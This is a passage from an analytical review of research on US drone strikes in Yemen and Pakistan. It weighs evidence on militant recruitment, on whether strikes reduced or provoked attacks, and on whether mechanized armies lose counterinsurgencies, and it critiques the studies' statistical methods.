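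Even so, the timing of AQAP's growth fits the collapse of the state better than the strikes. The group seems to have stayed fairly small in the year after al-Majalah. It grew during the uprising of 2011, when government troops abandoned their posts in the south and it captured towns. By Human Rights Watch's account, the number of US strikes quadrupled in 2012, but Knoll's membership figure for 2014 is no higher than Brennan's for 2012. The group grew to as many as 4,000 members after the civil war began.

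Human Rights Watch reports that AQAP drew hundreds, perhaps thousands, of fighters from Yemen's unemployed young men. Many switched to pro-government forces after the group lost its towns in 2012. Their switch is easier to explain if they had joined for pay or because AQAP was winning than if they had joined to avenge a relative.

The strikes could still have contributed to AQAP's growth. People angered by them might have taken years to join, and men who already hated the government and the Americans may have been the first to join when the state collapsed. American officials argued that AQAP would have grown even more without the strikes. Researchers can't test these claims with only a handful of membership estimates.

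The estimates also don't show whether the fourth claim is true. Suppose AQAP grew from 300 to 1,000 members while strikes killed 350 of them. That loss is plausible, since Human Rights Watch cites counts of at least 473 people killed in US strikes by 2013, most of them combatants. The group would have needed at least 1,050 new members, 700 to grow and 350 to replace the dead. The strikes would have increased its size only if more than 350 of those recruits, a third of the total, joined because of them. AQAP could therefore have recruited three times as many members as it lost even if the strikes had reduced its size overall.

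### The case that money and local politics matter more

American officials took the risk of recruitment seriously but doubted that it was happening in Yemen. RealClearWorld's *America's Failing Drone War in Yemen* (2012) quotes Daniel Benjamin, the State Department's counterterrorism coordinator, as saying in 2010 that the government did not want to remove one terrorist "while ten more are galvanized to take action". Two years later Brennan, who had acknowledged AQAP's growth, said there was little evidence that strikes were bringing it recruits.

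Christopher Swift, an American researcher, went to Yemen in 2012 to find out whether drone strikes were helping al-Qaeda recruit. He interviewed 40 people from 14 of the country's 21 provinces, including tribal leaders, Islamist politicians and Salafist clerics. None said the strikes were causing people to join al-Qaeda, and only five thought they helped the group more than they hurt it. Hot Air's *No, drone strikes aren't "creating terrorists"* reprints part of the *Foreign Affairs* article he wrote afterwards.

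Swift's interviewees talked mostly about poverty. Emptywheel's *The Real Blowback* (2012) quotes his descriptions of AQAP paying up to $400 a month, giving idle teenagers cars and rifles, and digging wells for weak tribal leaders who needed something to offer their followers. An Islamist member of parliament told him that in some districts al-Qaeda was "the best of several bad options".

These men were well informed, but they were not recruits. Some were fighting AQAP, and some had survived assassination attempts. They knew what the group offered young men but may not have known why a particular man joined. Some also had reason to emphasise poverty to a visiting American, because tribal leaders and politicians can benefit from development aid.

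The Washington Post and Swift did their interviews at about the same time and reached opposite conclusions. The newspaper spoke to victims' relatives and human rights activists in the south, while Swift spoke to older, conservative men from across the country. Both relied on people describing other people's motives, so neither set of interviews disproves the other. The interviews for *Droned Out?* have the same limitation.

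Emptywheel raises another objection to Swift's conclusion. Swift's interviewees said that Yemenis saw the strikes as an insult to national pride, and one told him that drones reminded people that Yemen could not solve its own problems. The strikes could therefore have helped AQAP by making the government look powerless. If so, poverty and local politics would be part of how strikes affect recruitment, rather than a separate explanation for it.

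### Shah's evidence from Pakistan

Shah (2018), in *Do U.S. Drone Strikes Cause Blowback?*, attributes recruitment in Pakistan mainly to political and economic grievances, state repression, the government's selective approach to militants, and militants forcing young men to join. Most of his interviewees from North Waziristan knew, or knew of, someone in their clan or village with links to militants. None of them thought those links resulted from a relative's death in a drone strike.

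An elder from a village near Miranshah said people heard rumours of men joining armed groups out of anger over the strikes. He thought this was possible but couldn't name a case, although he knew almost every family in the area.

In Shah's earlier account of the research, fewer than 15 percent of 147 interviewees supported the idea that families joined the militants for revenge. Shah also argues that a desire for revenge should have turned people against the Taliban, who had murdered hundreds of tribal leaders and others.

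The elder's knowledge of local families makes his answer more useful than an opinion poll. But many of Shah's interviewees were prominent people with reason to hate the Taliban, and the relatives of committed fighters were probably less willing to talk to him. Colonial-era law in the tribal areas also let the authorities punish a whole tribe for one member's offence, so people had reason to say that a cousin had been forced to join, not that he wanted revenge.

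Shah also used a 2017 police survey of 500 detained militants in Sindh, a province in southern Pakistan. The survey gives more direct evidence about recruitment because the answers came from militants themselves. When police asked what had finally drawn them into an armed group, 41 percent cited unemployment or money, 40 percent religion and 16 percent psychological problems.

None of the answers Shah reports mentioned drones, so a man who joined partly because of the strikes would have had to choose another answer. The detainees were also asked why they had started to think that violence in the name of Islam was justified. The most common answer, given by 41.4 percent, was that the West opposed Islam, and another 19.8 percent cited personal experiences. Either answer could reflect anger about strikes.

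Detainees also had reasons to tell the police what might help their case. A man hoping for leniency might say that he had needed a job, because that sounds less dangerous than believing in the group's cause. But blaming American drones might also have won him sympathy in a country where most people disapproved of them, so it is hard to know which way fear of the police distorted the answers.

The survey's distance from the strikes is a bigger problem than the risk of dishonest answers. Sindh is hundreds of kilometres from Waziristan, so the survey can test whether the strikes created militants across Pakistan, but not whether the brothers of people killed in them joined armed groups in response. Its results suggest that drones were not a leading reason for joining these groups in Sindh. Fourteen of the sixteen counterterrorism officers Shah interviewed agreed that militancy had led to the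 strikes, not the reverse, although they had a professional interest in that view.

Individual cases show that drones can be part of a militant's motive. Faisal Shahzad, a Pakistani-American who tried to set off a car bomb in New York's Times Square in 2010, told a court that attacks would continue until the United States stopped its drone strikes, left Iraq and Afghanistan, and stopped killing Muslims. Shah thinks Shahzad would probably have become a terrorist even without drones. Butt replies that proving otherwise is impossible, since nobody can separate one weapon from the rest of American policy in a bomber's mind. Butt is right that Shahzad's words count as evidence, but one man's grievances can't show how many others would not have turned to violence if the strikes had stopped.

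### Why a survey cannot settle it

Suppose a region has 500,000 adults, and two in every thousand, or 1,000 people, belong to an armed group. If a series of strikes leads one more adult per thousand to join, the group gains 500 fighters, more than AQAP had in total in 2009.

If a pollster interviewed 1,000 randomly chosen adults before the strikes and another 1,000 afterwards, and everybody answered honestly, the first poll should find about two members and the second about three. Chance would often hide this increase. In about one pair of polls in four, the second would find fewer members than the first, and in about one in six it would find the same number. To have a four-in-five chance of detecting the change at the usual level of statistical significance, the pollster would need to interview about 39,000 people in each poll.

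Members of armed groups would also lie, refuse to answer or be away fighting. Asking about sympathy instead of membership is safer, but it measures something different. Polls are therefore useful for testing the first two claims but of little use for the last two.

### Regan's review of the research

*Analyzing the Impacts of Targeted Killing* (Regan, 2023) summarises the broadest review of this evidence, which covers two decades of US strikes outside war zones. Mitt Regan, a law professor at Georgetown University, used more than 60 empirical studies and al-Qaeda's letters, as he explains in the Lieber Institute's *Drone Strikes, Military Advantage, and Armed Conflict* (2022). He concludes that strikes generally cause resentment of the United States where they occur, but that the evidence does not support the claim that this resentment leads to more sympathy for terrorist causes or more recruits.

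That seriously weakens confident claims that drone strikes bring armed groups new recruits, but it doesn't prove that strikes bring them none. A review is limited by the studies it covers, and studies of attitudes or attacks don't measure recruitment.

Regan also finds that strikes had no discernible effect on the growth of al-Qaeda as a whole. This is hard to reconcile with the view that strikes created far more fighters than they killed, which should have sped up its growth, or with the view that they created none, which should have slowed it unless al-Qaeda could easily replace its losses. The finding is consistent with strikes bringing in about as many people as they killed. Because al-Qaeda was spread across many countries, a local rise in recruitment also might not show up in the total.

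### What would count as direct evidence

The best evidence would be an armed group's membership records, showing when each member joined and from which village. Researchers could see whether more men joined from places that had been struck than from similar places that had not. Because the United States tends to strike where militants are already recruiting, researchers would also need to know where bad weather or a technical fault had prevented a planned strike.

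Records of family ties would improve the test further, because revenge should draw in the brothers and cousins of the dead, while propaganda could also draw in strangers. If 2 percent of victims' male relatives joined within two years, compared with 1 percent of similar men from the same villages, that would be strong evidence of revenge. Testing the fourth claim would also require counts of members who were killed, were captured or left.

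Interviews with former fighters could provide some evidence of whether drone strikes drive recruitment, if the interviewers did not work for the police and also spoke to men from the same villages who had not joined. They could ask each former fighter how he came to join before mentioning drones, then compare his account with the dates of local strikes. The young Yemenis who left AQAP in 2012 would have been good candidates for these interviews.

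## Did drone strikes in Pakistan reduce attacks or provoke them?

Studies disagree about whether the drone campaign in Pakistan reduced militant attacks or provoked more of them. Those that counted attacks only in the tribal areas (FATA) found a reduction, while those that covered the whole country mostly found an increase. The evidence that strikes reduced local attacks for a short time is reasonably good. There is also some evidence that they provoked attacks elsewhere, but the largest estimates of this effect can't be right, because they imply more attacks than took place.

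### Why simple comparison fails

The obvious test is whether attacks became more or less common after a strike. From 2006 to 2016, Pakistan suffered 11,461 terrorist attacks, about 2.85 a day, while the United States carried out 420 drone strikes, about one every ten days. Mahmood and Jetter (2019), in *Military Intervention via Drone Strikes*, found almost no relationship between strikes and attacks. In the week after a strike there were 0.05 fewer attacks a day than usual, a difference too small to distinguish from chance.

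This doesn't show that the strikes had no effect, because the United States did not choose when to strike at random. Suppose the CIA learns that militants in North Waziristan are about to bomb a market, and fires at them. If some of them survive and carry out the bombing, the strike will seem to have provoked an attack that was already planned.

The error can also make strikes look more effective than they are. While an armed group is choosing a new leader, its commanders may put off attacks and travel to meetings, which makes them easier to hit. If a drone strike kills some of them, the following month may be quiet, but it would have been quiet anyway. Mahmood and Jetter give other examples. A group that is growing stronger may attack more often and also catch more informers, which protects it from drones. If Pakistani forces arrest a senior militant, his information may lead to a drone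 strike while his absence disrupts his group's attacks.

The long-run trends don't settle the question either. In FATA, attacks began rising in mid-2007, about a year before strikes became frequent. Across Pakistan, strikes peaked in mid-2010, but attacks kept rising until early 2013, when they reached almost seven a day. The strikes may have contributed to a slow increase in violence, or violence may have risen for other reasons. To tell the difference, researchers need cases in which something other than the militants' plans determined whether a strike took place.

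### Fewer attacks in the tribal areas

Johnston and Sarbahi (2016), in *The Impact of US Drone Strikes on Terrorism in Pakistan*, argue that the exact week of a strike was close to random. Clouds could hide the target, the drone overhead might be unarmed or needed in another country, and an official who had to approve the strike might be off duty. They therefore compared weeks with and without strikes in each of FATA's seven agencies (districts) from January 2007 to September 2011. They also adjusted for anything that affected all seven agencies in the same week, such as a religious festival.

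An agency suffered 0.88 attacks in an average week and 0.68 in a week with a drone strike. That is 23 percent fewer, although Johnston and Sarbahi describe the effect as about five percentage points. The number of people killed or wounded fell from 2.77 to 1.73 for each additional strike, which they say probably overstates what drones could achieve. Attacks fell further when a strike killed a militant leader.

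They also tested whether the militants had moved elsewhere. Attacks fell within 25 km of a struck agency and didn't clearly rise at any distance up to 150 km. But the reduction didn't clearly last beyond the week of the strike.

The weekly count includes attacks that happened before the strike, and a strike on a Friday cannot have prevented an attack earlier that week. The random factors also explain only part of the timing. A drone crew needs a target as well as clear skies, and commanders travelling to a meeting provide one. Their group may also be attacking less that week because they are travelling. Johnston and Sarbahi themselves urge caution about treating the relationship as cause and effect.

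They also report fewer attacks on tribal elders. This finding is weak, because the averages they give imply only about 22 such attacks in their entire data set. The press reports behind the data probably missed most of the hundreds of killings that Coll describes.

*Drones, Surveillance, and Violence* (2019), by Asfandyar Mir and Dylan Moore, examines the drone programme as a whole rather than single strikes. Mir and Moore used details of the cooperation between the United States and Pakistan to compare places where drones could and could not fly. The programme was associated with 9 to 13 fewer insurgent attacks and 51 to 86 fewer casualties a month in the area it covered. That area had about 21 attacks and 100 casualties a month in the year before the programme, so the estimated reduction in attacks was roughly half.

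Missile damage alone could not account for a fall that large. Mir and Moore attribute much of it to the anticipatory effect, whose share they put at 75 percent, according to Saeed and Spagat. Militants who feared the drones moved less, communicated less and trusted one another less, which made attacks harder to organise.

Documents that US forces captured from al-Qaeda support this account. Johnston and Sarbahi cite letters in which Osama bin Laden told operatives to stay inside their safe houses on clear days and recommended moving to Kunar in Afghanistan, where mountains and trees would hide them. An operative waiting indoors for cloudy weather cannot collect explosives or meet an accomplice, even if no drone ever fires at him.

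The anticipatory effect also helps explain why Johnston and Sarbahi found a smaller reduction. If militants in North Waziristan feared drones every week, their behaviour would be disrupted even in weeks without strikes, and comparing one week with another would miss most of the programme's effect.

Comparing places also has a weakness, because it assumes that the places where drones could not fly show what would have happened elsewhere without drones. If militants moved there to escape the drones, violence there would rise, and the programme would look more effective than it was. An army offensive there would have the same result. Rigterink (2020) points out in *The Wane of Command* that neither study can show what happened outside FATA, although the United States was targeting groups that operated far beyond it.

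The economists David Jaeger and Zahra Siddique studied violence in Pakistan from 2007 to 2011 using a vector autoregression, which predicts each side's violence from the recent violence of both. According to Mahmood and Jetter's summary, they found that Taliban attacks rose in the first week after a drone strike and fell in the second. This could mean that the Taliban retaliated, or that they brought forward attacks they had already planned, which would leave the total number of attacks about the same. The method also can't account for plans that the attackers haven't yet carried out, so the problem of the group choosing a new leader remains.

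### Using the wind as an experiment

The ideal experiment would choose at random the days on which drones could fire. Mahmood and Jetter argue that wind had a similar effect. Drones are light, and a US military guide gives 15 knots (28 km/h) as the strongest crosswind in which a typical one can fly. Gusts in Miranshah exceeded that speed on 989 of the 4,018 days in their study.

This makes the wind an instrumental variable, provided that it affects later violence only by changing how many strikes occur. The method has two stages. The first uses the wind to predict strikes, and the second tests whether the predicted strikes are followed by attacks:

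strikes today = *a* + *b* × wind today + other factors + error

attacks per day over the next week = *c* + *d* × predicted strikes + other factors + error

The researchers want to know *d*, the effect of one strike. The second stage uses only the variation in strikes that wind predicts, so it should leave out strikes that happened because militants were about to attack or were travelling to a meeting.

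In the 2019 draft, when gusts were 10 km/h stronger, there were about 0.021 fewer strikes that day, roughly a fifth of the daily average. The results imply about 0.092 fewer attacks a day over the following week. If the wind reduced attacks only by reducing strikes, each missing strike meant 0.092 ÷ 0.021, or about 4.4, fewer attacks a day that week (the draft's exact figure is 4.377).

This method requires that wind affect drone strikes, and that it affect later attacks only through those strikes. Researchers check the first condition with the F-statistic, which by a common rule should be above 10. Here it was 12.3. On the second, Mahmood and Jetter found no clear relationship between wind and either attacks or Pakistani military operations on the same day. They also found that strikes in Pakistan did not predict attacks in Afghanistan. If they had, it would have suggested that something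 else was driving violence in both countries.

Bin Laden's advice about clear days suggests another way that weather could affect attacks. Bad weather grounds drones' cameras as well as their missiles, so militants may use it to move around and prepare attacks. If they do, more attacks would follow windy days, but Mahmood and Jetter found fewer. Militants' use of bad weather would have made their estimate too low, so it can't explain why they found that strikes provoke attacks.

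### Four attacks a day or four per strike?

According to the draft, one strike causes more than four extra attacks per day in the following week, and strikes caused 16 percent of all attacks in Pakistan. These two claims are inconsistent.

An extra 4.377 attacks a day for seven days would be about 31 attacks per strike. Across 420 strikes, that would be about 12,900 attacks, more than the 11,461 that occurred from all causes.

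The 16 percent comes from a different calculation. Mahmood and Jetter multiply 4.377 by the average of 0.10 strikes a day, which gives about 0.44 attacks a day, and compare this with the daily average of 2.85 attacks. This counts the extra attacks once per strike instead of once for each of the seven days. The result is consistent with a total of about four extra attacks per strike, since 420 strikes at 4.377 attacks each would be 1,838 attacks, or 16 percent of 11,461.

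The statistical model estimates an average per day, so it implies the larger total rather than four attacks per strike, which would at least be possible. Since the larger total is impossible, the estimate must be too high for a typical strike. The wind method measures only the effect of strikes that depended on the weather, and these may have provoked more attacks than others. It seems more likely, though, that the estimate for a single strike includes the effects of other strikes around the same time, or of something else that changed with the wind.

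The published version of *Gone with the wind* (Mahmood and Jetter, 2023) attributes up to 19 percent of attacks and more than 3,000 deaths to the drone strikes. Its main estimate is 2.93 extra attacks a day, lower than in the earlier version. If each of the 420 strikes led to that many extra attacks a day for seven days, the total would still be about 8,600 attacks, which is three-quarters of all attacks and far more than 19 percent.

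Another warning sign is that, in the draft, the number of extra attacks per day stayed about the same for up to 60 days after a strike. Mahmood and Jetter take this to mean that militants were carrying out additional attacks, not just changing the dates of planned ones. But retaliation for one strike should fade over two months, so a constant difference looks more like a difference between violent and quiet periods.

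### Newspapers, protests and web searches

Mahmood and Jetter used the same method to test whether strikes affected people outside the armed groups. They ran articles from *The News International*, a large English-language Pakistani newspaper, through software that counts emotional words. In the week after a strike, negative emotion and anger in articles about drones rose by about three standard deviations, a very large change. Articles that mentioned the United States but not drones also became angrier.

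The published version reports that positive emotions in articles about drones also rose. Mahmood and Jetter call this a polarised response, which fits the evidence that some Pakistanis welcomed the strikes. The software also measures words rather than opinions of the United States, and an article about a strike has to mention killing and death even if its author supports the strike.

The draft also reports two to four extra anti-American protests per day after a strike. This estimate has the same problem as the one for attacks. Two extra protests a day for a week after each of 420 strikes would total 5,880, but the draft's database contains only 3,745 such protests over eleven years, or fewer than one a day.

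Mahmood and Jetter also looked at Google searches in Pakistan. In the week after a strike, searches rose by 37 percentage points for "jihad", 33 points for "Taliban video" and 22 points for *Zarb-e-Momin*, an extremist magazine. Searches for "jihad" returned to normal within three weeks. Mahmood and Jetter acknowledge that "an online search for a radical term does not make a terrorist". Some of the people searching may have been attracted to militancy, but others were probably students, journalists or worried neighbours looking for news.

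They also found more attacks that no group claimed, and suggest that newly angry outsiders may have carried them out. But established groups also have reasons not to claim an attack, especially one that killed many civilians.

### The replication that added year effects

In *Comment on "Gone with the Wind"* (2023), Haddad, Hennicke and colleagues reproduced every result in the published article and then tested the main one. It held when they removed the control variables, used different software, or let an algorithm choose the controls, but not when they added year effects, which adjust for anything that made one year different from another.

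Suppose one year is calm and has 100 strikes, and another is windy and has 10. Wind will seem to prevent strikes even if, within each year, drones fired as often on windy days as on calm ones. Anything else that differed between the two years, such as the strength of the Taliban, could then be mistaken for an effect of the strikes. Controlling for year effects removes this problem by comparing windy and calm days within the same year.

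| | Published model | With year effects |
|---|---|---|
| Strikes per day for each extra unit of wind | −0.0028 | +0.0006, not distinguishable from zero |
| F-statistic (should be above 10) | 19.4 | 1.1 |
| Extra attacks a day after one strike | 2.93 | −3.74, with a standard error of 5.11 |

With year effects included, the relationship between wind and strikes disappeared. In 2013 and 2014, windier days even tended to have more strikes. The original model adjusted for a straight-line trend over time, which cannot capture the rise in strikes until 2010 and the fall afterward.

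If wind kept drones on the ground, the effect should be visible within individual years. Year effects discard a lot of useful information, as Mahmood and Jetter could reply, but nearly 4,000 days of data should still be enough to find it. Haddad and colleagues show that the wind is too weak an instrument to determine whether strikes reduced or provoked attacks. They do not show that strikes reduced attacks, because the estimate of −3.74 is so uncertain that it is compatible with a large reduction, a large increase or no effect. The findings on newspapers, protests and web searches depend on the same relationship between wind and strikes, so they are also in doubt.

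### Clouds, rain and a closed air base

Saeed and Spagat counted only suicide bombings, which are well documented and which the Taliban used often. They also used different instruments. One was the weather, because cloud and rain block a drone's cameras and can scatter the laser that guides its missiles. The other was the closure of Shamsi, an air base in south-western Pakistan from which the CIA flew drones. Pakistan closed it to the Americans after NATO forces killed 24 Pakistani soldiers by mistake in November 2011.

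A study of strikes in North Waziristan from July 2008 to the end of 2016 found that each strike led to 0.37 to 0.45 extra suicide bombings somewhere in Pakistan within a week, and at least one within a month. About three-quarters of the extra bombings in the first week took place 100 to 300 km from North Waziristan, an area that includes several large cities. The strikes had almost no effect beyond 400 km.

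Saeed and Spagat attribute 27 to 33 percent of Pakistan's suicide bombings to drone strikes. This share matches the first-week effect of 0.37 to 0.45 bombings per strike. The data cover about 297 strikes and 407 suicide bombings, so at that rate the strikes would have caused 110 to 134 bombings. At one bombing per strike, they would have caused 73 percent of the bombings. The full four-week estimate of about 1.6 per strike would mean about 475 bombings, more than there were. Strikes often came in quick succession, so the four-week figure for one strike probably includes reactions to the next.

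These results depend mostly on the base closure. It predicts strikes better than cloud and rain do, but it happened only once, so using it means comparing the years before November 2011 with the years after. Saeed and Spagat adjust separately for 2011, 2012, 2013 and the army offensive that began in June 2014. This leaves only the last few weeks of 2011 and the first half of 2014 to estimate the closure's effect. Pakistan's government held peace talks with the Taliban in early 2014, which could have reduced suicide bombings regardless of drone strikes.

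The Taliban sometimes described their attacks as retaliation for drone strikes, including their March 2009 attack on a police academy in Lahore. Such claims suggest that strikes provoked at least some attacks, but a group can also use a strike to justify an attack it would have carried out anyway.

Mahmood and Jetter also used a weather-based method and studied Pakistan over nearly the same years, but they looked at suicide attacks separately and found no significant increase within two months of a strike. They suggest that preparing a suicide bomber may take longer than that. This explanation is consistent with a reaction in the first week only if the Taliban kept trained bombers ready.

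### What happened when a strike killed a leader

Anouk Rigterink, a political scientist at Durham University, compared strikes that killed the leader they targeted with strikes that missed him, rather than relying on the weather. Whether a missile kills its target often depends on luck, such as whether he has just left the house. The militants know in either case that the Americans found him, so the main difference is whether he is still alive to lead.

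Rigterink read reports of 443 strikes between 2004 and 2015 and identified 45 that targeted recognised leaders, of which 15 killed the leader and 30 missed. She counted attacks worldwide by the 13 targeted groups, adjusting for lasting differences between groups and for events that affected all of them in the same month.

After a drone strike killed a group's leader, the group carried out more attacks than groups whose leader survived a strike. The increase was 47.7 percent in the second month, 70.3 percent in the third and 52.5 percent in the sixth. In the other months, the difference was too small to distinguish from chance. Strikes that missed the leader had no detectable effect on the number of attacks.

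Rigterink thinks the best explanation is that leaders lose control of their fighters. Leaders often want less violence than their men, because they have learned that killing Muslim civilians loses the group support. A new leader has less authority to stop such attacks. He also has to hide from the drones, so he can't easily hold meetings or punish people who disobey him.

Several findings fit this account. Attacks on civilians and unclaimed attacks both rose. Groups were more likely to split or fight among themselves, although there were only 40 recorded cases of infighting. The increase in attacks was also larger among groups that had been tightly controlled from the center, which had more control to lose. Strikes that killed civilians were not followed by more attacks, which counts against the idea that public anger caused the increase. But attacks on military targets and claimed attacks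 also rose, so some groups may have wanted revenge or to show that they could still fight.

The result's main weakness is that it depends heavily on counting attacks by al-Qaeda's foreign branches. Rigterink included branches in countries such as Iraq and Yemen because al-Qaeda's leaders in Pakistan tried to direct them and some branch leaders spent time in FATA. When she left most of these branches out, the effect disappeared.

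The branches matter because they carried out nearly all the attacks. Of the 1,849 attacks that Rigterink attributed to al-Qaeda, only 44 were by its central organisation or its South Asian branch. AQAP, the branch in Yemen, carried out 907, and its growth had little to do with who was running al-Qaeda in Waziristan. The successful strikes also came, on average, about two years later than the misses, when the war in Yemen was getting worse. Rigterink's adjustments account for changes that affected all 13 groups, but not for a war that mainly helped one of them.

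Saeed and Spagat also found a larger reaction when strikes killed leaders, with 2.78 extra suicide bombings within a week. They used different data and a different method, so their result gives Rigterink's finding some independent support. But the estimate is only marginally significant, and its F-statistic of 8.9 is just below the usual threshold.

### Which disagreements are real?

Much of the apparent conflict comes from researchers measuring different things.

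| Study | Attacks counted in | Period | Outcome | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Johnston and Sarbahi | FATA | 2007 to September 2011 | Terrorist attacks, mainly on civilians | Weeks with and without a strike | Fewer in the same week |
| Mir and Moore | Parts of FATA | From the year before the programme | Insurgent attacks and casualties | Places where drones could and could not fly | 9–13 fewer attacks a month |
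| Jaeger and Siddique | Pakistan | 2007 to 2011 | Taliban attacks | Recent strikes and later attacks | More in week one, fewer in week two |
| Mahmood and Jetter | Pakistan | 2006 to 2016 | All terrorist attacks | Windy and calm days | More, but not reliably once year effects are added |
| Saeed and Spagat | Pakistan | July 2008 to 2016 | Suicide bombings | Good and bad flying weather; before and after a base closed | More within a week and a month |
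| Rigterink | Worldwide | 2004 to 2015 | Attacks by the targeted group | Leader killed or missed | More in three of six months |

The studies disagree partly because they count attacks at different distances from the strikes. Drones could have made it harder to organise an attack in North Waziristan while giving militants in Peshawar or Rawalpindi a reason to carry one out. Johnston and Sarbahi would have seen only the first effect, because their count left out distant attacks, including most of the suicide bombings that Saeed and Spagat attribute to strikes.

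The studies may disagree about killing leaders because they cover different periods. Johnston and Sarbahi found fewer attacks in the week a leader died, and Rigterink found more from the second month. Both could be right if a group needs a few weeks to recover and its new leader then fails to control it. Hiding from drones could also reduce some attacks and allow others, because a commander who stops using his phone can't organise attacks or forbid them.

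The studies also measure different effects. Mir and Moore estimate the effect of having drones overhead for years, whether or not they fired, while Saeed and Spagat estimate the effect of one more strike. A drone campaign could reduce violence overall even if each strike provoked some. In that case, the United States might have done better to keep the drones flying and fire less often, although nobody knows how long militants would have stayed afraid of drones that rarely fired.

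Mahmood and Jetter found that strikes increased attacks both inside FATA and in the rest of Pakistan, so distance from the strikes can't explain why their results differ from those of Johnston and Sarbahi or Mir and Moore. The failure of the wind instrument is a good reason to trust Mahmood and Jetter less on this point, but it doesn't prove the other two studies right. Neither has fully ruled out that strikes happened when militants were already attacking less, or that violence moved elsewhere.

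Jason Lyall found that insurgents attacked more after air strikes in Afghanistan, which also seems to contradict Johnston and Sarbahi's findings on Pakistan. They reply that he counted attacks on foreign troops, who were not openly present in FATA. Militants there had fewer chances to retaliate for a strike by ambushing a patrol. This is plausible, but Pakistani soldiers were in the area, and militants did attack them.

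The biggest unresolved question is whether the campaign increased or reduced the total number of attacks, which depends on how many attacks each strike provoked. In 2010 the United States carried out about ten strikes a month. If each provoked four attacks somewhere in Pakistan, as the 16 percent figure implies, that would be about 40 extra attacks a month, far more than the 9 to 13 that Mir and Moore think the programme prevented. If each provoked only one, the two effects would roughly cancel out. No study has measured the number of provoked attacks well enough to tell which is right.

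## What is lost when machines replace soldiers among civilians?

Soldiers who stay inside vehicles, or control a weapon from far away, talk to fewer civilians and probably learn less from them. In Iraq, a US division that patrolled mostly on foot received a growing number of tips. A neighbouring division that relied on armoured vehicles arrested three times as many people a day, many of them innocent. It is less clear that machines make governments lose wars or kill more civilians. Most of the research is about tanks and other armoured vehicles rather than drones or robots.

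### Why soldiers in vehicles might learn less

Lyall and Wilson (2009) argue in *Rage Against the Machines* that governments began losing to insurgents when their armies came to depend on machines.

Until the First World War, armies took most of their food, water and fodder from people living near the fighting, often by force. This was brutal, but it kept soldiers in constant contact with civilians. They learned the local languages and found out who held power and who might work with them, so they could reward or punish particular people.

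An army with tanks and trucks needs fuel and spare parts, which villagers can't supply. It also needs many of its soldiers to drive, repair and guard the vehicles, which leaves fewer to walk around and talk to people. Its troops live on large, isolated bases and can cross a district without stopping. Lyall and Wilson call the result "information starvation".

An army that knows little about a village can't easily tell insurgents from their neighbours. If it arrests or shoots the wrong people, staying out of the rebellion no longer keeps civilians safe, and some turn to the insurgents for protection. Others may want to help the army but see that soldiers who stay behind armour won't be there when the insurgents come looking for informers.

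### Why governments started losing

Lyall and Wilson tested this argument on 286 insurgencies between 1800 and 2005. Each war had at least 1,000 battle deaths and rebels who used guerrilla tactics. They counted a government as winning if it destroyed the insurgent organisation or ended the war without political concessions.

Great powers won nearly 81 percent of these wars before the First World War and 40 percent afterwards. For other states, the share fell from 80 to 33 percent. Both declines may have been larger, because rebels whom governments wiped out in the nineteenth century are the most likely to be missing from the records.

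After the First World War, nationalism also spread, colonial empires broke up and news began to travel faster. Lyall and Wilson acknowledge that several causes could explain the difference between the two periods, so they also compared armies within the later one. They calculated the number of soldiers per armoured vehicle in each country's army the year before a war, then estimated how this ratio and other factors affected the government's chance of winning.

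| Difference between wars after 1917 | Estimated fall in the government's chance of winning | Uncertainty range |
|---|---|---|
| Army in the most mechanized quarter, not the least | 50% | 7% to 89% |
| Insurgents had both foreign aid and a refuge abroad, not neither | 87% | 52% to 119% |
| Government was a foreign occupier | 59% | 27% to 86% |

A chance can't fall by more than 100 percent, so these ranges are only rough. Even so, foreign support for the insurgents seems to have mattered more than armoured vehicles.

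The link between vehicles and defeat remained when Lyall and Wilson adjusted for the decade and region of each war. This makes it harder to attribute the link to worldwide changes such as the end of empires, but it doesn't prove that the vehicles caused the defeats. Some of the most mechanized armies belonged to poor countries such as Afghanistan, Angola and Yemen, which may have lost because their governments were weak. The study adjusts for this using energy consumption per person, a crude measure of how well a state functions. It also counts all the vehicles a country owned, so a government that kept thousands of tanks on one border and fought rebels in the jungle with light infantry could count as highly mechanized.

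In *International System and Technologies of Rebellion* (2010), Stathis Kalyvas and Laia Balcells argue that world politics changed the relative military strength of states and rebels, and that insurgency was the main form of civil war only during the Cold War. If rebels became stronger while armies were buying more vehicles, the vehicles could seem to have caused defeats that had another cause. Lyall and Wilson adjust for the Cold War and for foreign aid to rebels, which partly answers this objection.

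Their result for helicopters is more relevant to drones. Since 1945, governments that used more than 25 helicopters in a war won 4 of 32 wars, and the rest won 41 of 103. But governments may send more helicopters to wars that are already going badly. This problem is more likely with the helicopter count than with the vehicle count, because only the helicopter count measures what governments used during the war.

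### Two American divisions in Iraq

The national figures can't show whether soldiers in vehicles learned less from civilians, so Lyall and Wilson compared two US divisions that controlled neighbouring parts of northern Iraq in 2003 and 2004. They used military records and a survey of 25 soldiers and marines.

| | 101st Airborne Division | 4th Infantry Division |
|---|---|---|
| Soldiers | 20,000 | 17,000 |
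| Soldiers per vehicle | 68 | 10 |
| Helicopters | 161 | 96 |
| Civilians in its area | 6.4 million | 3.4 million |
| Patrols a day | 200–250, mostly on foot | 169, mostly in vehicles |
| Arrests a day | 11 | 33 |
| Soldiers killed | 84 | 34 |

The figure of 169 patrols is for a task force of 35,000 soldiers that included the 4th Infantry Division. The task force patrolled more relative to population, with about 50 patrols a day per million civilians compared with 31 to 39 for the 101st. If patrols explain why the two divisions had such different results, what soldiers did on them must have mattered more than how many there were. Many soldiers in the 4th Infantry Division never left their vehicles. One soldier from the 101st said it was impossible to make contact with people "at 20-30 miles an hour".

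The 101st received no tips in May 2003, about 150 a week by September and 370 a week by January 2004. It used these tips to find weapons and arrest particular suspects. The Army's inspector general found that the 4th Infantry Division was "grabbing whole villages" because its soldiers could not work out who mattered. The 101st recorded about five attacks a day, while the 4th had the highest known attack rate of any US Army division in Iraq.

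Foot patrols were only one reason for the tips. The 101st, under David Petraeus, also set up an anonymous telephone line, worked with tribal leaders and created jobs. Lyall and Wilson give no matching count of tips for the 4th Infantry Division. The 4th's area included Tikrit, Saddam Hussein's birthplace and home to many of his generals, where people had more reason to fight the Americans. Lyall and Wilson call the comparison suggestive rather than definitive.

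The comparison also makes the helicopter result look less convincing, because the division that learned more had more helicopters. Both divisions had enough vehicles to count as highly mechanized on the study's scale for national armies. Machines evidently did not stop soldiers from meeting civilians when commanders sent enough troops out on foot.

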